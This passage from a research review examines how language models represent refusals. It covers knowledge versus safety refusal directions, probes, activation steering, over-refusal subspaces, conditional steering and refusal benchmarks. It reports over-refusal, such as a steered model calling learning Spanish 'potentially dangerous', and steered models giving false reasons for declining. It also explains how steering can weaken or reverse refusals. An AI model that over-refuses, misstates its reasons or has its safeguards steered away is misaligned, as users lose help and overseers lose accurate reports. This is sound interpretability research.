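Son and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the controls from those for the matching refusals, which gave one arrow for knowledge and one for safety at every layer. At the layer where the two arrows were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models, or an angle of 37 to 46 degrees. Two random arrows in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

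The similarity peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers and stayed high afterwards. The extra training lowered the peak slightly in all three families. In two newer models, the peak was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B). A separate set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

To divide each arrow into a shared and a distinct part, the team drew a third arrow halfway between the two. The shared part of each arrow lies along this halfway line, and the distinct part is at right angles to it. If both arrows have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the parts have lengths

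$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{distinct} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

The shared part came to 0.92–0.95 and the distinct part to 0.32–0.39. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up to 1, and the distinct part makes up 10% to 15% of the squared length. Both figures follow from the cosine by arithmetic, so they add no further evidence.

The geometry also forces the two distinct parts to point in exactly opposite directions. The method can therefore find only a single line with knowledge at one end and safety at the other, not unrelated features for ignorance and safety.

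Son and colleagues also tried to rule out the shared templates as an explanation for the likeness between refusals. They compared the activations before any subtraction and found that the two kinds of refused prompt were less alike than the two kinds of control. In Llama, for example, the similarity was 0.90 for the refused prompts and 0.94 for the controls. They conclude that the templates don't explain the likeness. But the controls share the templates too, so high similarity among the controls is what templates would produce. The subtraction is a better safeguard, because it cancels whatever a refused prompt and its control have in common.

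### Training a probe on one reason and testing it on the other

A probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a refusal if the total passes a threshold. Son and colleagues trained one probe to tell the unanswerable questions from their controls and another to tell the forbidden requests from theirs. Then they tested each probe on the other probe's test prompts. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models, where guessing would score 0.50.

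| Probe trained on | Knowledge prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The safety probe worked about as well on knowledge prompts as on new safety prompts, but the knowledge probe was not much better than guessing on safety prompts. The gap also appeared in the newer models, on the XSTest set and in models trained in the opposite order. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend mostly on the part that both kinds of refusal share, while knowledge refusals depend more on a part specific to them.

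The wording of the prompts could explain the asymmetry more simply. A probe could identify nearly all the unanswerable questions by detecting invented names, but this would not help with the request about Sarah Johnson. The safety prompts have no such clue, so their probe may have had to rely on something more general. If so, the asymmetry shows which clue was easiest to learn, not how the model decides. The gap is already present in early layers, where activations probably reflect mainly the words of the prompt. Using obscure real people in the knowledge prompts would remove the invented-name clue.

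A misplaced threshold could also lower the accuracy. Suppose unanswerable questions score 8 on the knowledge probe and their controls score 2, and training puts the threshold at 5. If forbidden requests score 4 and their controls 1, the probe ranks every forbidden request above its control but labels none of them as refusals, so its accuracy is 50%. AUC, the usual ranking measure, would avoid this problem. It is the chance that a probe scores a random refusal above a random control, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

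Son and colleagues did use AUC for two other probes. A probe that detected refusals of either kind scored about 0.45 higher than a version trained on shuffled labels, while a probe that told the two kinds apart scored only about 0.11 higher than its shuffled version. This supports their view that the part the two kinds share dominates.

### Committing to a refusal and then giving the grounds

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing through the shared part, then specifies whether the grounds are ignorance or a rule. The evidence for this order comes mainly from the last layers. The team took the line that separates knowledge from safety at the final layer and measured how far each arrow extended along it at every earlier layer. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the model, then moved sharply apart near the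 end.

Part of this result is built into the method. Because the two distinct parts are opposites, the arrows must end up on opposite sides at the final layer. The arrows' lengths also affect the result, because the team measured distance along the line, not the angle. Differences between activations can grow across layers. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the change that accompanies refusal grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. If the arrows in Son's models lengthened similarly, even a constant angle between them could look like a late split. The team got similar results with lines taken from other layers, but that check alone doesn't rule out an effect of length. Dividing each distance by the length of its arrow would rule it out.

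The late split could also reflect the wording of the reply. A model's last layers have to choose the next token, and refusals for different reasons often start with different words. Son and colleagues checked which tokens each final-layer direction made more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The direction between the two reasons favoured "Based" and "presently" at the knowledge end and "legal" and "privacy" at the safety end. One would expect these words in the replies themselves. Itai and colleagues note that Andy Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 work established the refusal direction as a research tool, left out late layers to avoid directions that merely reflect output tokens.

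To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the reason for refusing, researchers could train a model to give the same bare apology for every refusal and repeat the measurement. If the late split disappeared, it would have been mostly due to wording. If it remained, the last layers would contain information about the reason that isn't needed to produce the reply.

Son and colleagues suggest that selective control probably requires acting on the later stage. But if that stage only chooses the words, a control there would change the reason the model gives, but not its decision. In their demonstration on one matched pair, steering with the distinct parts shifted the replies between talk of uncertainty and talk of safety. Joad and colleagues saw the same kind of change in wording when they steered refusals of plainly harmful requests.

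### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model presumably has to detect something wrong with a request before it commits to refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for that earlier step by reading the activations at the last token of the user's own words and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the few fixed tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn. Son and colleagues measured only at the end of the whole prompt.

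Zhao's team first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked where the model's mistakes fell:

| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the user's words | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complies | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
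| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the user's message, the model's activations cluster by how harmful the request is, but a few tokens later they cluster by what the model is about to do. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a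 request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to have pushed the model towards words of refusal, such as "No", even when that meant denying an obvious danger.

In the discussion under the team's post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

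These findings suggest another reading of the matched-prompt study. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to refuse to give either Zane Carter's or Sarah Johnson's number, so we would expect a large shared part there. The two reasons could still have been distinct a few tokens earlier. In that case, the model would first recognise a problem, then commit to refusing, then choose the words, and Son's "specify" stage would express a reason that the model had already represented.

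Studies of other models support this order for harmful requests. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* locates the detection of harm in the middle layers. At every layer, its harm direction is nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) covers six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A probe could read harmfulness throughout the reasoning, while the strong signal for writing a refusal appeared at the start of the answer. Neither study tested ignorance, so a model may detect a missing fact in some other way.

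The order may also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and reports that refusal depended on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third. In the fourth, the evidence didn't settle which of these it depended on. Some of the models committed to a refusal early, and others could still reverse it.

For should-not refusals, the model's earlier judgment of harm looks more useful for separate control than the refusal itself. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a control that acted on that judgment would have more differences to work with.

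### What a filter for clear refusals leaves out

Son and colleagues started with 600 pairs of prompts, each containing one unanswerable prompt and one forbidden prompt. Automatic rules cut these to 475, and a language model's judgment of their quality cut them to 384. Of these, 269 had suitable controls. The team kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused both prompts in the pair and answered both controls. In a sample of 75 sets, human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic checks (kappa = 0.82).

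The last step removes the models' mistakes, the kind of case that let Zhao's team distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In the two sets that remain, the models refuse every unanswerable question and answer every answerable one. The direction from one set to the other therefore combines recognizing that a question has no answer with deciding to refuse, and the data can't separate the two. Adding unanswerable questions that the models answered with a guess would make that possible.

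The filter also removes borderline cases, where cross-effects are most likely, and is meant to remove requests with more than one reason for refusal. The rules therefore rejected any forbidden request with an invented target. But a model is also unlikely to know a real target's private details, such as Sarah Johnson's phone number. Some safety refusals in the set may therefore also reflect ignorance, which would make the safety arrow more similar to the knowledge arrow.

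Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested models on mathematical and programming questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often answered anyway, in this case with 0, even though their activations contained information that the question was impossible. In 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the reply began, with an average AUC of 0.94.

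That direction was nearly at right angles to the one for safety refusals, with an average cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu also compared impossible questions where a model acknowledged the problem with ones it simply answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the direction for recognizing impossibility but only 0.08 with the one for safety refusals. When models did acknowledge a problem, they hardly ever used refusal language. The large overlap in Son's study may therefore depend on choosing questions that models decline with an apology.

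The two studies' cosines aren't directly comparable, because Du and Hu first removed the main differences among answerable prompts, such as topic and format. Before that step, their average was 0.24, and one combination of model and question type reached 0.78, near the top of the range in the matched-prompt study. After they corrected both directions in the same way, no combination exceeded 0.16. Son's controls should already cancel much of the variation in topic and format, but not a contrast between people and institutions. Applying Du and Hu's correction to the 213 sets would show how much of the overlap remains.

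Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, studied more varied reasons for not answering: passages that lack the evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises. They extracted the direction that these had most in common and found it only partly aligned with the direction for safety refusals. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 denied that there was any record of such a person when steered towards abstention, but said that it couldn't provide information on that when steered towards safety refusal. Changing one kind of refusal still affected the other, so directions that are only partly aligned aren't necessarily independent.

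### How models represent over-refusal

An operator may also want to reduce mistaken refusals without affecting justified ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. The mistaken refusals, or over-refusals, were of harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as translating a sentence about killing someone or labelling its sentiment. They found that the direction for refusing harmful requests is much the same across tasks, while the direction for over-refusals changes from task to task.

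The size of this difference depends on the model. For each task, the team computed a direction for each kind of refusal, then measured how much of each set the best single direction could account for.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Only Llama has a large gap between the overall directions for the two kinds of refusal. Their cosine was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where they were nearly the same. Some of Llama's gap may be noise, because five of the six tasks that produced a useful number of over-refusals had only 11 to 18 each, and averages of so few examples vary by chance. Maskey and colleagues describe the over-refusal result as established on Llama and weaker elsewhere.

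A probe could separate over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the first layer. The team warns that the probe may have been detecting differences in the prompts, which came from different datasets and were worded differently.

Maskey's team also found that over-refusals were grouped with answered requests for the same task, not with refused harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite at the end of the prompt. The results may be compatible, because Maskey's prompts used several very different task instructions. The activations for translation and sentiment prompts, for example, could be so far apart that the smaller shift towards refusal doesn't move a prompt out of its task's group.

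*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) describes mistaken refusals that do seem to share the general refusal direction. The paper studies disclosures of suicidal thoughts, which call for support rather than refusal. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, failed to engage with between 21% and 28% of them. The team computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and found evidence that it contributed to these refusals too. Such disclosures may resemble harmful requests more closely than a translation task does. If so, how much an over-refusal shares the mechanism of a justified refusal may depend on the kind of mistake.

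## Strengthening one kind of refusal and measuring the rest

Two refusal directions can be far apart in a model's activations, yet steering with either can have the same effect. Andy Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues asked whether other kinds of refusal have their own directions, and how strengthening each direction affects a model's refusals.

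### Eleven directions

The team computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Five are CoCoNot's categories. Four come from SorryBench, a collection of unsafe requests, and cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. The other two come from XSTest and from WildGuardMix, a broad safety dataset. For each direction, the team used 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, all several generations old.

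The table gives the cosine similarities between five of the directions in Gemma.

| | Humanizing | Incomplete | Unsupported | Crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanizing** | 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| **Incomplete** | | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| **Unsupported** | | | 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| **Crime** | | | | 1 | 0.92 |
| **Hate speech** | | | | | 1 |

Two directions typically have a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. A clustering algorithm divided the 11 directions into two groups that roughly match cannot and should-not refusals. The average similarity is 0.64 within the cannot group, 0.71 within the should-not group and 0.42 between the groups. One example of the imperfect match is the direction for unqualified advice, which falls in the should-not group but has a similarity of 0.67 with the direction for indeterminate requests.

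Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. When the team drew fresh sets of prompts from a single category, the resulting directions had average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

The middling similarities between categories are harder to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the benign average were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign average would meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. A similarity of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common.

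Differences between datasets may also raise the similarities. Only the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions come from comparing prompts within one dataset. Their average similarities to the four cannot directions are 0.24 and 0.12, while those of the other should-not directions range from 0.43 to 0.64. Son and colleagues found still higher values, 0.70 to 0.79, with their matched prompts, so the measured similarity depends heavily on which prompts are compared.

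### Steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. At the strengths reported in the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones with every direction. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly with 10 of the 11 directions. The direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusals at about 50% and raised Llama's only to between 65% and 70%.

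The team concludes that the directions work like a single control knob for refusing and differ mainly in how the model phrases its refusals. To measure the phrasing, they used a language model to classify the steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. The unsteered model had refused all of these prompts. With the seven should-not directions, the most common rationale in every model was safety or ethics. The next table shows the most common type of reply and its share for the four cannot directions.

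| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Indeterminate | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Unsupported | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |

The effect on phrasing is clear in Gemma and less consistent in the other two models. In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful prompts it had refused before, so strengthening one kind of refusal can weaken another.

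The directions could reflect the prompts' topics rather than the model's reasons for declining them. To check, the team rewrote the 32 prompts used to compute a direction so that they would elicit a different kind of refusal on the same topics, then recomputed the direction. The unsteered Gemma called human taxidermy illegal when asked about the procedures for it. It replied instead that an AI can't perform actions in the real world when steered with a direction computed from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond its capabilities. Rewriting the prompts this way raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50.

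The other five rewritings did much less. Three that turned "cannot" prompts into safety prompts raised the number of safety rationales from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. Two that turned safety prompts into other kinds of request had no measurable effect. The team suggests that a plainly harmful request still gets a safety refusal however it is phrased. The evidence that the directions follow the rationale more than the topic comes mostly from one of the six rewritings.

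### Lower strengths

When a model refuses nearly everything, no direction can look selective. The team also steered at lower strengths, where Gemma's results vary more. Each cell gives the range across the directions in a group, as a percentage of prompts refused.

| Strength | Cannot directions: harmful | Cannot directions: benign | Should-not directions: harmful | Should-not directions: benign |
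|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95 | 20–24 | 93–97 | 21–29 |
| 30 | 91–96 | 38–40 | 95–99 | 56–82 |
| 60 | 94–100 | 47–71 | 99–100 | 96–100 |
| 100 | 98–100 | 88–97 | 100 | 98–100 |

At strengths of 30 and 60, the should-not directions cause far more refusals of benign prompts than the other directions do, but this may only mean that they take effect at lower strengths. Steering along the crime direction at strength 30 makes the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. Steering along the humanizing direction at strength 60 makes it refuse 100% and 66%. Both directions apparently lead to the same trade-off, though humanizing needs about twice the strength, which supports the idea that refusal has a single control.

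Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts is already close to the ceiling at the lowest strength, so Llama is a better test. At a strength of 1, well below the 2.5 used for the main results, the should-not directions raised Llama's refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 58% on average, while the cannot directions raised them only to 50.5%. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 26% to about 31% with both groups. The should-not directions therefore added about twice as many refusals of harmful prompts for a similar increase in over-refusal. This difference would not have been visible at the higher strength. It suggests selectivity but doesn't prove it, since there were only 100 prompts of each kind.

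The starting points are also uncertain. By design, an unsteered model should refuse 50% of both sets, but the detailed results for Llama start at 44% and 26%. Gemma's refusal rate on benign prompts at strength 10 is also far below 50%. Either weak steering lowered the rate, which seems unlikely for all 11 directions, or the team's second measurement of refusals didn't match the original classification of the prompts.

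A more basic limit is that the test set distinguishes only harmful prompts from benign ones. The team tried 11 controls but measured only two rows of the cross-effect matrix. Neither row covers a "cannot" reason, such as an incomplete request, so the results can't show whether the direction for incomplete requests raises refusals of those requests more than refusals of harmful ones.

Son and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They steered with their knowledge and safety directions and measured refusals separately on the answerable controls for each kind of refusal. In Llama, either direction greatly increased refusals on both sets of controls. The increases were moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. A model should answer all of these controls, so the experiment measures how over-refusal spreads but doesn't cover borderline requests that an operator might reasonably want refused.

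Joad and colleagues found that weakening the safety direction left roughly 30 to 50% of non-safety refusals in place, most consistently in Gemma. If one mechanism produced every refusal, the non-safety refusals should have disappeared along with the safety ones, so some of them seem to depend on something that the safety direction doesn't capture. Strengthening is poorly suited to finding such causes, because a strong enough push towards refusal makes the model refuse whether or not it has other reasons to.

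### Geometric and causal distinctness

Directions can be geometrically distinct, meaning that they point different ways, without being causally distinct, meaning that steering along them has different effects. Suppose that a model's later layers multiply the activations $x$ by a list of weights $w$, add up the results, and refuse if the total passes a threshold. Steering along $\hat{r}$ with strength $m$ changes the total to

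$$w \cdot (x + m\hat{r}) = w \cdot x + m\,(w \cdot \hat{r}).$$

A steering direction $\hat{r}$ affects the decision only through $w \cdot \hat{r}$. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. But if the weights $w$ are $(0.7, 0.7)$, steering with either direction at strength $m$ adds $0.7m$ to the total and produces exactly the same refusals. The rest of each direction could still affect other things, such as the wording of the reply.

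This simple model fits Gemma's results if the humanizing direction adds about half as much to the total, per unit of strength, as the crime direction does. It also predicts that as the strength rises, prompts will switch from answers to refusals in the same order whichever direction the engineer uses. The published refusal rates aren't enough to test this, because two directions that each make a model refuse 66 of 100 benign prompts might have as few as 32 refused prompts in common. Comparing the lists of refused prompts would show whether the two directions act as one control.

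Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a shared core of features. They used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's activations into 16,384 features. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each one fired on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered, and kept the top 1,000. At the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists, such as those for requests to pick stocks, transcribe audio or draw a landscape.

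On this account, steering in any direction strengthens the core, which produces the refusal, while the tail influences the refusal's style. Steering with only the ten highest-ranked features for each category gave about the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals, but steering with random features had much weaker effects.

The size of the core probably overstates how much the categories share. Comparing every kind of refusal with benign prompts makes the lists more alike, as it does the directions. The cut-off of 1,000 features is also high. Khindkar and Povarova, who used a sparse autoencoder from the same collection, report that only about 91 features are active at once at the middle layer, so a list of 1,000 may include many that are rarely active and have little to do with refusing. The overlap among the top ten would be more informative about steering.

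Some shared features also have no obvious connection with refusal. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most. It described feature 550 as a request for harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the datasets, and as a request for an unsupported format when they came from CoCoNot. The feature might respond to any request to produce a piece of content. If so, the two kinds of refusal would share it because the requests are similar, and the overlap would be little evidence about the decision to refuse.

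### The same refusals in different words

Steering can also change a refusal's wording without changing whether the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova tested this in Gemma 2 9B with ten prompts about the model's own instructions, such as a request to reveal its safety guidelines. The unsteered model refused or deflected these, usually by talking about itself as an AI. The researchers then added the direction that separates harmful requests from neutral questions.

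As they increased the strength, words and phrases associated with harm rose steadily from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens in the replies. Steering with random directions of the same length gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, and the replies remained fluent. When asked for its guidelines, the unsteered model introduced itself as Gemma, an AI assistant, while the steered model said that it could not provide information that might be used to harm others.

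The sample is small and covers only one kind of request and one family of models, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the unsteered replies contained none of the listed phrases, while every steered reply had at least 3.8 per 100 tokens. A smaller Gemma model showed the same change, but weaker. The list of phrases is a bigger concern. It includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

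The reverse experiment had less effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The researchers describe the first effect as roughly ten times as large, but the increases are 7.8 and 2.5, a ratio of about three. The two phrase lists also differ in length, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

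Steering also led the model to give false reasons for declining harmless requests. In a separate test with 50 neutral questions, the researchers raised the features linked to harmful requests, and the model refused to answer eight. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "potentially dangerous". When they raised the self-reference features instead, it said that as a language model it couldn't personally learn.

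These results are a reason to evaluate a per-reason control by the kinds of requests the model refuses rather than by the reasons it gives in its replies. After steering like Khindkar and Povarova's, an operator who counts refusals by stated reason would see more refusals that cite safety and fewer that mention being an AI. The operator might conclude that one control had gone up and another down, although the model was refusing nearly the same requests as before.

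### Steering towards missing-evidence refusals

In their October 2026 study, Suresh and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, using only harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the image. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model answered anyway from the average for questions it refused. Because all the questions were unanswerable, the direction reflects the choice between refusing and guessing.

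They also used much milder steering than Joad used for the main results, so the ceiling was not a problem. With no added instruction, the replies to 900 test questions changed as follows.

| Model | Answer to evidence-based refusal | Answer to generic refusal | Refusal to answer | Net increase in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 61 | 29 | 18 | 72 |
| InternVL3-8B | 32 | 28 | 20 | 40 |
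| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 31 | 38 | 47 |

An evidence-based refusal explains that the image doesn't contain the answer, while a generic refusal gives no clear reason. Across all three models and seven arrangements of instructions, steering raised the evidence-based refusal rate by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. It also produced generic refusals and made the models answer some questions they had previously refused. The team calls the steering direction "neither reason-pure nor monotonic".

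The generic refusals are weaker evidence of a cross-effect than that description suggests. A model that declines without explanation may still be declining because the image lacks the answer. The labels are based on the wording of the reply, which Khindkar and Povarova's results show can easily change.

The direction did not make the models refuse everything. They refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on a general test barely changed. But the image requests are so easy to answer that a small increase in caution might not affect them. The study included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether this direction would raise safety refusals.

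### Detecting the category first

Conditional steering avoids the need for a separate push for each reason. In Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a detector first checks whether a prompt belongs to a chosen category. Only if it does, the software adds a general refusal direction:

$$x' = x + g\,m\,\hat{r}, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the detector's score passes its threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

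The detector compares the prompt's activations with a vector computed from examples of the category. The refusal direction comes from 100 neutral instructions, each paired with 100 refusing and 100 complying openings. It therefore contains little information about any particular reason for refusing, so all the selectivity has to come from the detector.

With a single detector for harmful requests, the percentage of prompts refused changed as follows:

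| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Harmless: before | Harmless: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the detector, the same push also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen refused to name two countries that use the euro, citing its capabilities. With the detector, it answered, but named the European Union as one of the countries.

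Lee and colleagues also built detectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. An operator can join them with "or", so that the model refuses if any of the chosen detectors fires. An operator can also restrict the model to one subject by adding the push whenever that subject's detector does not fire. This restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories.

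Such a system can have separate controls even if the model has only one general mechanism for refusing. Suppose that the detector for control $j$ fires on a fraction $q_{ij}$ of the requests with reason $i$, whatever the model would have done with them. If the push turns a fraction $s$ of answers into refusals, the cell in the cross-effect matrix is

$$C_{ij} = q_{ij}\,s\,(100 - R_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage refused by default. Take a privacy detector that fires on 95% of privacy requests and 4% of questions about obscure facts, with the model refusing 40% of each by default. If the push always works, privacy refusals rise by 57 points and ignorance refusals by 2.4, an entanglement ratio of 0.04. The similarity between the two refusal directions doesn't enter into the calculation. Joad's finding that every direction pushes towards refusal in general is therefore no obstacle to controls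 of this type.

The detectors have to be accurate. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a classifier that detects ten categories of harm from the activations at the last token of a prompt. Its AUC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate speech. The average was already 0.903 at the first layer, so much of the information is probably in the words of the request. That would help an operator who wants to control topics. Ignorance is harder to detect, because one model may be able to answer a question that another can't, and the wording of the question may not show whether a given model can.

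Long prompts are another difficulty, because a few harmful words can barely change an average over many harmless ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a harm detector to switch on a single refusal direction. It handles long prompts by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on categories of harm. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares ordinary and conditional steering one harm category at a time and reports refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. These results show how much each method over-refuses, but not how steering refusals in one category affects refusals in the others.

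Detectors are less useful when an operator wants fewer refusals. Turning off a detector removes only the refusals that the added push caused, not the model's own. Lee and colleagues could also reduce refusals in a chosen category by reversing the push. But when they combined rules that reduced some refusals with rules that increased others, the rules sometimes conflicted and the increases became weaker.

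Mixed requests cause a further problem, even with perfect detectors. Suppose an operator relaxes privacy refusals, and a user asks for the mayor's mobile number, which the model has never seen. The privacy detector fires, and the reversed push makes the model less likely to refuse for any reason, including ignorance. The model may then invent a number. To prevent this, the operator would need a second detector for missing knowledge and a rule that gives it priority over the first.

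## Refusals by reason in released models and products

Steering needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But anyone can send the same requests to many models and compare how often each one declines. If refusals for two reasons have a common source, models that often refuse for one reason should also often refuse for the other.

### Different kinds of harmful request

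Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed how 81 models responded to 398 requests from HarmBench, a safety test. About half of the requests ask directly for something harmful, a quarter put such a request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Two language models graded the replies, and a reply passed only if both gave it full marks for safety.

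Some requests are harder to pass than others, so the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a pupil and each request as an exam question:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's tendency to respond safely, $b$ is the difficulty of the request, and $a$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. One version of the analysis gives each model a single $\theta$ for all requests, and another gives it three, one for each type of request. The team hid a fifth of the results and measured how well each version predicted them using log-loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for giving every result a 50% probability. The best single-tendency version scored 0.322 and the three-tendency version 0.258. A version with seven tendencies, one for each topic, was hardly better,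 at 0.255.

Models that did well on direct requests usually did well on scenarios too, with a correlation of 0.79. Performance on copyright requests was less correlated with the other two, at 0.45 for direct requests and 0.60 for scenarios. In the seven-topic version, most pairs of topics that didn't include copyright had correlations between 0.65 and 0.85.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs from the other categories because the result depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes whatever its policy on copyright. The copyright score therefore mixes models that decline because they should not reproduce the text with models that cannot reproduce it.

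With the copyright requests excluded, separating direct requests from scenarios improved the predictions only from 0.293 to 0.278. The gain appeared in every repetition, so the two types aren't identical, but they differ in format rather than in the reason for refusing. For ordinary harmful requests, a model's caution looks fairly close to a single tendency.

Models can refuse different kinds of harmful requests at very different rates even when those rates are highly correlated across models. Li and colleagues found that their 16 models declined 95% of requests about violent crime and 92% about sex crimes, but only 47% of those for specialised advice. If every model refused advice requests half as often as violent crime requests, the correlation between the two rates would still be 1.

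### Different kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. The questions come from 20 datasets, which the team grouped into six scenarios:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
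- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted clarifying questions and corrections of false premises as abstentions, as well as outright refusals. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A model can therefore get credit even when it abstains for the wrong reason.

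GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, though not in general. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details.

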